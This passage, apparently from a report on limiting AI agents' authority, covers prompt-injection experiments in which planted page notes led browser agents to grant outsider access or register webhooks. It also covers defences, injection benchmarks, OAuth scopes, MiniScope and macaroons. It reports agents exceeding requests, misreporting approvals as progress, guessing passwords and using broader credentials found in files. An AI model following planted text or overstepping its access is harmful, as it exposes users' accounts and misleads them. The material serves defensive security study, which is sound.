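Some extra calls may be welcome, so the researchers also asked people to judge 340 of them. They rated 71% as unwanted, 12% as wanted and the rest as neutral. For vague requests, the unwanted share was lower, at 64%, because an agent that looks further sometimes finds what the user would have asked for next.

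The test shows that agents can regularly exceed a request, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. It measures access to private data and uses made-up tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would delete or buy something unasked. It also didn't include any models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which made the models in the PocketOS and Operator cases.

The most effective remedy in the test was a list of permitted tools in the agent's instructions. When the list contained exactly the tools needed, the average ratio fell to 0.96, and the agents still called 95% of the needed tools. But whoever writes the list has to know the right tools in advance. Agents without a list were asked to justify each planned call and then remove those they couldn't justify. On moderate and vague requests, this reduced the unneeded exposure of personal data by 43%, but the share of needed tools called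 also fell, from 94% to 89%. Asking only for justifications increased the exposure by 9%.

The lists also had to be exact. When Zhang and colleagues added unneeded tools to them, excess calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of tools added.

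## How planted instructions make an agent misuse a login

An attacker can make an agent misuse a login by writing instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a product review, a support ticket or an email. The attacker doesn't need a password or a cookie, because the agent already has the user's. The damage can be similar to the deletion of the PocketOS database or the purchase of Fowler's eggs, though nobody tried to mislead the agents in those cases. An agent that follows such instructions is a "confused deputy", a term for a program tricked into misusing its authority, and this problem is much older than language models.

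### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find errors.
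2. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, and had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To make this possible, it gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
3. The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
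5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler had that right only so it could store statistics. The compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

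The obvious repairs didn't work well. If the compiler refused every file in SYSX, it would turn away people with legitimate access to that directory, while refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose one of its two authorities for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that the customer should give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give the compiler for that file.

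### A web page in the customer's place

A browser agent acts with the authority of the user's session, but a web page can determine what it acts on. *The Agent Clicks Approve* describes how the page can specify the request to approve, the button to press or the address to enter, and nothing checks that the user's authority was meant for that choice. Tymshare had invited its customers to name a file, whereas a user who asks for a summary of a page hasn't invited the page's author to choose anything.

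Tymshare's command for choosing an authority would also be hard to copy in an AI agent, because a language model has to infer whose wishes it is carrying out. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote a customer's output, so they could choose the right authority for each.

Where an agent runs determines which logged-in sessions a planted instruction can exploit. *Mind the Web* distinguishes agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, with access to her open sessions, from agents that start a clean browser on her computer. A clean browser has no sessions until someone logs in, but the agent may still be able to read local files. Other agents run on a company's servers, separate from her browser and files. Some of these, including Operator, let her log in and can keep the login for later sessions.

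*Mind the Web* tested four agents in 2025 with planted text meant to make them leak passwords, turn on a camera or post in the user's name, among other things. It reports attack success rates of 80% to 100%. The text was worded as helpful guidance for the task rather than as an open command to ignore the user, which the paper argues makes it less likely to trigger an agent's safety mechanisms.

### Why defences against request forgery don't help

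Web developers have long dealt with another kind of confused deputy, cross-site request forgery. Suppose a woman has logged in to an online shop and then opens a malicious page in another tab. The page contains a hidden form with a new delivery address filled in, and a script submits it to the shop. Her browser attaches the shop's cookie to the request, so the shop changes the address.

The shop can prevent this by checking that the request came from its own page. For example, it can put a fresh secret value in every form and refuse any submission without that value. The malicious page can't copy the secret because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages.

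Neither protection stops an agent, even though both work as designed. The agent reads the planted text on one site, opens the shop's real page, fills in the real form and submits it, including the secret value. The shop receives the same request the woman would have sent. The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but the attacker's instruction passes from one site to the other through the model's input.

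Clickjacking is a closer comparison. The attacker displays a genuine page inside a disguised frame, so a user who thinks she is clicking on something harmless presses a real button. Sites defend against this by blocking other sites from framing their pages. That defense doesn't stop instructions planted for an agent, because the agent opens the genuine page directly.

### An experiment with consent screens and webhooks

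*The Agent Clicks Approve* measures how often planted text gets an agent to give an outsider lasting access to an account. The June 2026 experiment used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in agents built on Browser Use, an open-source framework. A test server hosted all the pages under separate names, so the browser treated them as different sites. The agents' standard prompt did not mention security.

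In the consent scenario, a user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. Someone has added a two-sentence note to the page, worded like an ordinary workflow notice, that presents an access approval as a step to finish first. The note links to a genuine consent screen on another site, where an outside application is requesting access to the user's account. The only button on the screen grants that access.

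The other scenario involves a webhook, a setting that makes a service send notices of certain events to a chosen web address. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the planted note supplies an address on an outside server. Once the agent registers that address, the service is set to send the account's future billing events there. The user delegated the setup work but did not choose where the data would go.

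Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs, 53 with consent screens and 20 with webhooks. The consent screen displayed a permission code containing the word "privileged", and some versions also included an instruction to review the request before approving it, but the agents approved it anyway. They then reported the approval to the user as progress on her task. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, the agents sent no requests to approve or register anything in any of 92 runs, so the planted text caused the behaviour.

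The 100% rate applies to a direct note in the main body of a page. On another version of the consent pages, GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, approved the request in 4 of 10 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in all 10. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku and in none with GPT-5.4.

### A written policy and a check at the service

One defence was to add a paragraph to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt stating that only the user's task could authorize an approval or a change of access, that text on web pages was untrusted, and that the agent should refuse unrelated requests for access. The model still approved the planted request in 7 of 10 runs, and it failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had asked for.

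With the same paragraph, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on the other version of the consent pages. Those pages labelled the parties' roles in their code and web addresses, and used terms such as "OAuth consent" that matched the wording of the policy. A developer who tested only on such pages could easily overrate the defence. Each version was tested only ten times, however, so the 95% confidence interval for the 7-in-10 result is wide, from 35% to 93%.

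The other defence, the authority envelope gate, leaves the agent alone and changes the service:

1. Before the agent starts, the service receives the task's authority envelope, the set of approvals or registrations that the task authorizes. An approval is identified by the application and the account, and a webhook by its exact address. A request for a summary has an empty envelope.
2. The agent works as before, with the same prompt and the same session.
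3. When the agent submits an approval or registration, the service compares the details with the envelope.
4. The service completes the request if it matches and returns an error if it doesn't.

| Task and page | Defence | Runs in which the action was completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note; the task doesn't name the action | None | 73 of 73 |
| Planted note; the task doesn't name the action | Written policy (consent scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5) | 7 of 10 |
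| Planted note; the task doesn't name the action | Check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| The task names the action | Check at the service | 73 of 73 |

The agents followed the planted note just as readily with the gate in place. They sent 103 requests in the 70 gated attack runs, because some retried after an error, and the service rejected all of them.

This result mainly confirms that the check worked as programmed, because the attack tasks had empty envelopes and the server was bound to reject any request. The controls are more informative, since a gate that blocked everything would have failed the 73 runs in which the user did name the action. In another control, the user authorized the right application for one account, but the page requested access to a different account. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all 5 of its runs, and the gate rejected it each time.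 GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and submitted nothing.

The gate didn't keep the access approval out of what the agents told their users. In 49 of the 53 gated consent runs, the agent listed the approval as a next step in its final answer, and in two others it wrongly stated that the access had been approved. A user who trusts the answer may approve the access herself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* therefore recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly, not through the agent's summary.

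### From the test site to a real service

The test server had no login and didn't ask for fresh proof of identity before an approval. Some real services do ask. GitHub's sudo mode, for example, covers authorizing an outside application, so an agent there might have run into a password prompt. The 73 completed attacks show what happens when a service accepts the existing session as enough.

The envelopes are a bigger obstacle. The experimenters either wrote them in advance or extracted them with a program that recognised only the two task wordings used in the legitimate runs. Real users can phrase a request however they like, so a working system would need to turn free text into an envelope, and its mistakes would block wanted actions or allow unwanted ones. The experiment didn't measure how often that would happen. The envelope also didn't state how much access the application should get.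 An outside application chooses the permissions it requests, so a real envelope would have to specify those permissions too.

Even when the envelope is correct, a vague request can cause the gate to block a legitimate action. If a user asks an agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, the gate rejects a valid webhook address that appears only in the guide, and the user has to repeat the request with the address included. This restriction prevents text on a page from determining which address the agent uses.

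A real service would also have to recognise that an agent is using the session, and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange this because it controls both. For a webhook, the comparison could instead happen in the agent's browser, because the request contains the whole address. A consent approval is harder to check there because only the server has the full record of the pending request.

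The gate protects only the operations that have it. The login still gives the agent the user's full authority, so an attacker could try to steer the agent to an unguarded operation with the same effect. The same kind of comparison can cover amounts and recipients as well as applications and addresses.

### Injection rates for browser agents

Newer models resist planted instructions much better in their developers' tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a browser test with 129 environments that the company kept out of training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see them. The attacker had 10 attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting.

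| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode adds two safeguards around the model. One checks incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and the other blocks potentially dangerous actions. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs with at least the first safeguard, so the figures without safeguards describe the model alone rather than what a customer would experience.

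Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies and found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 included one injection test, which covered connectors and used known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic also reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. Its benchmark covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen, but has no separate category for browser use. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds at 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt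 injection. Anthropic says it understands that the other models were tested through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

An attack's success rate in one test is weak evidence of how well a different attack will work. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 in an earlier browser test succeeded 12.0% of the time without safeguards, even though the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The same model followed the planted note in every undefended run of *The Agent Clicks Approve*. The note contains no instruction to disobey anyone, which may be why it worked so well.

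The same model can also do worse against a stronger attacker. In the September card, Gray Swan's older automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 in coding tasks with the safeguard that inspects incoming text turned off. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. With the safeguard on, it succeeded in 18.21% and found at least one working attack in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. A separate safeguard against cyberattacks redirected some of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, but the attacks also succeeded against Opus 5.

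Testers developed the browser attacks in the September card against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. A low success rate for such attacks is good news, but attacks tailored to the newer model might succeed more often.

### Will better models make permission limits unnecessary?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) suggests in its headline that the problem may be nearly over, but it also reports OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If agents almost never follow planted instructions, narrowing their permissions may not seem worth the extra work.

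The zero in Anthropic's browser test is weak support for this argument because it depended partly on safeguards. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. The safeguards stopped nearly all successful attacks even on Opus 4.8, which was far easier to mislead. One of these safeguards works by blocking actions. Resistance to injection also doesn't depend only on a model's ability. Mythos 5 performs about as well as Opus 5 on many of Anthropic's capability tests, but attacks on it succeeded eight times as often.

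Even with zero successes in 1,290 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.23% at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. They weren't fully independent, because each environment accounted for ten of them, so the uncertainty is greater.

The expected loss from planted instructions can be written as

expected loss = n × p × h

where n is the number of planted instructions that agents read, p is the probability that an agent follows one, and h is the average loss when it does. Better models reduce p. Narrower permissions limit h, because an agent can't carry out an operation outside its authority footprint, whatever it has read.

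Suppose 100,000 agents each read one planted note telling them to buy a gift card. At a rate of 3.70%, 3,700 would try, and at 0.23%, 230 would. If the agents have full access to their users' shop accounts, each attempt could cost as much as the saved card allows. If they can only list orders and download invoices, they can't buy anything. Attackers can reuse the same text at almost no cost, so the number of agents that read it may grow as more people use agents. An attacker will normally choose the most valuable operation within reach, so a full login also increases the harm each attempt can do.

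A low injection rate doesn't rule out an agent's own mistakes either. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 was much harder to mislead with planted text. During internal use, an early version of Opus 5 began guessing passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. A limit enforced by the service applies equally to mistaken requests and those planted by an attacker.

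Permission limits have drawbacks, and a good model may be enough for an account where misuse would do little harm. The limits also can't prevent misuse of access that the task needs. An agent that answers a user's email has to read and send messages, so planted text could still get it to send a private message to the wrong person. Preventing this depends on the model recognising the trick or on a check of the recipient.

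## Limited tokens and why their permissions are still broad

An agent can present an OAuth token with named permissions instead of the owner's login, and the service then refuses everything outside those permissions.

### An OAuth grant for the shop account

Suppose the invented shop offers an OAuth scope called `orders:read`, which covers 9 of its 18 read operations. The user still wants last month's invoices.

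1. The agent's program sends her browser to the shop's authorization server. The request identifies the program and lists the scopes it wants, here only `orders:read`.
2. She logs in at the shop, which displays a consent screen with the program's name and a short description of the scope, such as "View your orders and invoices". She approves.
3. The shop sends her browser back with a one-time code, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. The shop either records the token's account, scopes and expiry time or writes them into the token and signs it.
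4. The program lists the orders and downloads the invoices, presenting the token with each call. Each time, the shop confirms that the token is genuine and current, then checks that it includes the scope the operation requires. If the agent tried to place an order, the shop would return a 403 error.

The final check can be simple. In a code sample from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the server verifies the token's signature, splits its scope text into separate names, and raises an error if the required name is missing.

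The token now allows 9 operations (its authority footprint). The task needs 2 of them, so the excess falls from 38 operations to 7. The token excludes all 22 operations that change something and 9 of the unneeded reads. The agent can no longer buy a gift card, close the account, or use the shop to send her details to anyone.

These benefits hold only if the agent has no other way into the account. If the agent also works in a browser where she has logged in to the shop, it can still perform all 40 operations using her login cookie. The PocketOS agent found a broader credential in an unrelated file, and an agent with a narrow shop token could do the same.

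Limited tokens also depend on the program requesting only narrow permissions, because the program chooses the scopes in step 1. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues in which 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary scopes.

OAuth at least spares users from setting up the permissions themselves. Railway (2026), which hosted the PocketOS database, added an OAuth login in January. Before that, users connecting an outside platform had to create a token with the right scope, paste it in and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions."

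### Expiry, audience and token exchange

An access token often lasts only minutes or hours, but the agent's access can last much longer. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

A token can also remain valid after the agent has finished its task, or expire halfway through, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using an administrator scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The call goes ahead because the token is still valid and the scope is sufficient.

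A token can also have an audience, the one service that should accept it. The program names that service when it requests the token, using an OAuth extension called resource indicators. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to name the MCP server this way, even if the authorization server doesn't support the extension. If an agent connects to a malicious recipe server, that server can't reuse the agent's token at the user's calendar. An audience doesn't limit what the agent can do with a token meant for the calendar.

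When one service has to call another, it can use token exchange. It sends its current token to an authorization server and receives a different one for the next service. An MCP server, which isn't allowed to pass on its client's token, can get its own token for the calendar service it calls this way. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), token exchange can represent both delegation and impersonation. With delegation, the new token identifies both the user and the program acting for her, while with impersonation it identifies only the user.

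The new token can have fewer permissions, but the authorization server has to enforce that. Surapani and colleagues describe how a restriction can get lost between programs. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the task's read-only limit. The second agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts its call.

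### Fine-grained API keys

Some services now offer similar limits for API keys. Personal access tokens for DigitalOcean, which rents out servers, used to give either read access or read and write access to all of a team's resources. In April 2024 DigitalOcean added custom scopes, so a token can now be allowed to create a server but not to change the firewall.

Cloudflare's Access product controls who can reach a company's internal applications. Cloudflare (2026) added a permission that lets a token end a user's Access sessions but not change the organisation's settings. Twilio (2025), which provides phone and messaging services, introduced restricted keys in December 2025, and offered them only in the United States. It refuses any API request made with a restricted key that falls outside the permissions the user selected.

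Services that offer narrow token permissions often still offer broad ones, which can expand after a user grants them. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* explains that the scopes included in "Read Only" and "Full Access" expand automatically when the company adds operations. An agent given a "Full Access" token last year may therefore have abilities that didn't exist when the user granted it.

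Other services don't offer this choice. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only key. Someone replied that a token inherits its user's access, and suggested inviting a second user with a more limited role. An agent could likewise have its own account with a limited role, but only on services that let several people share a workspace. Most shops and mailboxes have one owner with full rights.

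### The user's rights and the agent's ceiling

In a company, the person using an agent may have fewer rights than the agent's own credential. The agent should then be able to do only what both allow. If U is the set of operations the user may carry out and C is the ceiling that the company has set for the agent, then

allowed operations = U ∩ C

Suppose a company limits its agent to reading invoices and payroll records. A trainee who may read and edit invoices but not see payroll asks the agent for help. The only permission they share is reading invoices. If the company checked only the agent's limit, the trainee could ask the agent for everyone's salary. If it checked only the trainee's permissions, a planted instruction could get the agent to edit an invoice.

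Surapani and colleagues give the same two reasons for the rule: a user may request something that the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan caps the permissions for each role, limits them further based on the task, and bans certain combinations of permissions.

A service can apply a person's access restrictions to an agent only if it can identify who the agent is acting for. Railway lets companies restrict which projects each person can see, and applies those restrictions to people who sign in, including through its MCP server. But a workspace token identifies only the workspace, so Railway can't check a person's project membership, and the token gives access to every project. Anyone using an agent with a workspace token can therefore get around the restrictions. Railway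 advises customers to treat the token as equivalent to administrator access.

On the shop account, the user may do everything, so the intersection is the same as the agent's ceiling, the nine reads in `orders:read`.

### Starting with few scopes

An agent often can't know at the start which permissions a task will require. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification therefore recommends starting with few scopes and requesting more when necessary. The November 2025 version added this incremental consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

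For example, an agent connects to a calendar server without a token. The server returns a 401 error that specifies the scope for reading events, and the client asks the user to grant it. When the user later asks the agent to move a meeting, the server returns a 403 error with the code `insufficient_scope` and the scope for changing events. The client asks the user to approve both scopes, receives a new token and retries the request.

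How well this works depends on the server. If its first error doesn't name any scopes, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, but if a developer lists every available scope, clients that follow the recommendation will request them all.

Permissions also accumulate. The specification now makes the client responsible for requesting new scopes together with those it requested before, because a token with only the new ones could fail at the next step. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that didn't combine them and got stuck in an endless loop. But combining scopes means that an agent that moved one meeting in March may still be able to change the calendar in June.

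Within a single task, requesting permissions one step at a time seems to add little unnecessary access. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight operations, each within one Google API. A program that always chose the narrowest grant sufficient for the next step ended with the smallest grant that covered the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. The simulation didn't include permissions left over from earlier tasks.

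### Tasks with no single smallest grant

Least privilege seems to require the smallest grant that is sufficient for a task, and a task may have more than one. Xu calls a sufficient grant minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. Two sufficient grants can both be minimal if each allows something the other doesn't.

Xu looked for such cases in the tables Microsoft and Google publish to show which permissions allow which operations. Microsoft's tables cover Graph, the company's interface to Microsoft 365 data, and list 22,305 pairings of a permission with an endpoint (an address that programs call). Google's tables cover 23,852 operations, which Google calls methods.

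One task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Someone worried about deleted data might prefer the read-only scope, and someone worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery`. (Xu identifies changes mainly from the type of HTTP request, which may be why a scope labelled read-only has 61 of them.)

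The difference can be much larger on Graph. For listing and creating OAuth permission grants, one minimal permission reaches 355 endpoints and another reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at 4, the highest level on its privilege scale, so an administrator couldn't tell them apart by rating alone. Even the permission that reaches 11 endpoints can do harm, because creating a permission grant can give another program access to the organisation's data.

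On Graph, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no unique smallest grant, depending on whether a program acted for a work user, for itself or for a personal account. The highest rate, for personal accounts, comes from only 24 tasks. On Google, 3.2% of the tasks built from resources had no unique smallest grant. Xu attributes this lower rate to narrower scopes within each service.

Xu generated these tasks from the structure of the tables instead of observing what agents do. A Google task, for example, consisted of all the operations on one kind of resource. The percentages therefore measure how often the published permissions leave a choice for such tasks, not how often a working agent faces one. The tables also omit limits on particular files or records.

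Models don't always choose the best grant when several are available. Xu gave six frontier models a mix of minimal and larger grants and told them to take the one with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. In a separate experiment with only minimal grants, telling the models how many operations each grant allowed made them choose the narrowest one more often, 79.9% of the time instead of 54.6%.

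Agents may be less careful when nobody has told them to minimise their authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A vendor could also remove the need to choose between two competing grants by adding a permission that covers only the operations they share.

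### How MiniScope computes a set of scopes

A program can choose scopes without relying on a language model's judgment. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that sits between an agent and the services it uses:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to find which scopes allow which methods. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader.
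2. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope displays a permission request.
5. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and forwards permitted calls with the user's real credential, which the agent never sees.

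For the third step, let x(s) be 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(s) be the number of methods that s allows. The solver minimises

cost(s₁)x(s₁) + cost(s₂)x(s₂) + … + cost(sₙ)x(sₙ)

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan. This is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for all the calls together. Suppose the shop also has a `documents:read` scope with 5 operations, covering invoices and four kinds of document unrelated to orders. It is the narrowest scope for downloading an invoice, but listing orders requires `orders:read`, so the agent would end up with both scopes and 13 operations. The solver would select only `orders:read`, which also covers invoices and allows 9 operations. Such overlaps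 are common in real services. In Google Calendar's API, for example, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

The result depends on how the solver weights each scope. In Xu's BigQuery example, a solver that counts methods would choose `bigquery` over the read-only scope, although `bigquery` allows more changes. Adding the weights also counts a method twice if two selected scopes allow it, so the set with the lowest total doesn't always grant the least access. Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of weights open, so a developer could weight changes more heavily than reads.

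Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. They compared the permissions it chose with those chosen by five models given the same plans and documentation. For requests involving several applications, the permissions GPT-5 chose allowed an average of 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen3's allowed 2.19 times as many. This comparison used MiniScope's own solution as the standard, so no model could do better than MiniScope. Its solving and checking added only 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

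The researchers also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support their listed actions. They found six connectors that asked for too much. The table shows the number of methods allowed in each case:

| Connector | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, sufficient | Claude, requested | Claude, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
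| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

A connector's list of actions doesn't reliably show what its token allows. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors, for example, offered only read actions but requested permission to change and delete emails and events. Claude's extra permission for Google files was optional. The companies may have changed these requests since the paper appeared in December 2025.

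MiniScope has two weaknesses in enforcing least privilege. It finds the scopes for the agent's plan, but that plan may go beyond what the user requested, so the user has to notice and refuse the extra permission. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a granted scope, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

### When narrow tokens don't work as intended

A service's developers can make a token's permissions too narrow as well as too broad. On Railway, a project token is meant for automated work in one environment of one project. 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that such a token can create, update and delete storage volumes but can't rename one. The rename request contains the volume's identifier but not its environment, so Railway can't check the request against the token's limits and refuses it.

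The user says the only workaround is to use a workspace or account token. A team that wants its software to rename one volume would then have to give that software access to at least every project in the workspace. Refusing the rename does little to protect the data, because the project token can already delete the volume. A person could presumably rename it by hand, but a team that automates its deployments is trying to avoid manual work. Railway has marked the report as under review.

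A DigitalOcean token could do more than its scopes indicated. A token with permission to create Droplets (virtual servers) but not tags could still create a tag by including it in the request for a new Droplet (DigitalOcean, 2025). The service checked whether the token could use the Droplet endpoint but didn't check its permissions for every kind of resource the request affected.

A new tag is minor, but DigitalOcean describes a general flaw that let customers use the endpoints for one type of resource to act on others. In February 2025 the company planned a fix that would also restrict existing tokens. In April it decided that tokens created before the fix would keep their wider access, so that customers' programs wouldn't break, and that only newer tokens would need every relevant scope. It planned to introduce the fix with custom roles, a feature it announced on 30 June 2025. Owners of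 older tokens would have to replace them to get the stricter check.

Such errors also affect any calculation of the smallest grant. MiniScope guarantees its limits only for services that behave as documented, and Xu's footprints come from published tables. If a service has a gap like DigitalOcean's, the real footprint is larger than the calculated one.

### Any recipient and any invoice

Even a token that works as intended usually permits a kind of action without restricting its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes scopes as covering operators, such as "send", but not operands, such as the recipient and the message. Permissions for individual tools can be even broader. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a file tool that both lists and deletes files. If a user tells her agent's software to always allow this tool, she approves both actions, because the software checks only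 the tool's name.

A service could define more scopes, but it couldn't define one for every recipient or date. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a program include these details in its request. Zhu and colleagues note that MiniScope could also limit an agent to the one Slack channel named in its plan, whereas Slack's usual permission allows messages to anyone in the workspace. They left this out of the basic design because users who had to approve every recipient might stop reading the requests. With `orders:read`, the shop's customer has fewer decisions to make, but her agent can still download all her invoices.

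## Limits on the amount, recipient and object of an action

A person who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob wants one particular payment. *Beyond OAuth* calls this payment an operation, which consists of an operator (transfer) and its operands ($100 and Bob). An ordinary scope covers only the operator, so a bank that relies on it will also let the agent transfer $900 to a stranger.

The bank can check the details too if the token lists them, if the credential carries its own conditions, or if the bank works out from the user's request which payment to expect.

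### Rich Authorization Requests

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details` to OAuth. A program can use it to describe the permission it wants, alongside a scope or instead of one. This is a shortened version of their sample request:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50"},
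  "creditorName": "Merchant A"
}
```

The full sample also includes the merchant's account number and the address of the payment service. The bank shows the user the request, and if she approves, it links the details to the access token. When the agent presents the token, the payment service can refuse a payment of any other amount or to any other account.

The bank must reject a request that contains a type or field it doesn't know. That way, if a program sends a maximum amount to a bank that has no field for it, the program gets an error instead of a token without the limit.

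Each entry in these requests covers every combination of the values it lists. For example, an entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" requests permission to read and write both types. A program that only needs to read contacts and change photos should send two separate entries.

Lodderstedt and colleagues let each service define its own types, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request permits less than another. Programs also have no standard way to find out which fields a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way to find out, along with a standard error for requests that lack necessary details. Until services adopt something like it, an agent can't easily make a request with the right details at an unfamiliar shop.

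The agent's program writes the request, so a misled agent can request a €900 payment to the wrong account. The details in the request therefore protect the user only if she reads them on the consent screen and the agent can't click "approve" for her.

### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

A macaroon is a bearer credential to which any holder can add conditions without contacting the service that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and called these conditions caveats. Adding a caveat is a form of attenuation, which means making a weaker credential from a stronger one.

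The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service has a secret root key K and gives each macaroon an identifier n. The first signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

Each new condition c then changes the signature, with the old signature serving as the key:

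new signature = HMAC(old signature, c)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the conditions and only the latest signature. When someone presents it, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with the signature it received. It also checks that the request meets every condition.

A macaroon's holder can always add a condition, because that requires only the latest signature. Removing one would require an earlier signature, which the macaroon doesn't contain. Adding a looser condition doesn't raise the limit, because every condition must hold. A macaroon with the conditions "at most $30" and "at most $500" still allows only $30.

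### Reordering paper for at most $30

Suppose the invented shop issues macaroons, and the user tells her agent, "Reorder paper, at most $30, to the saved address." An app on her phone holds a macaroon that covers the whole account and has the signature s₀.

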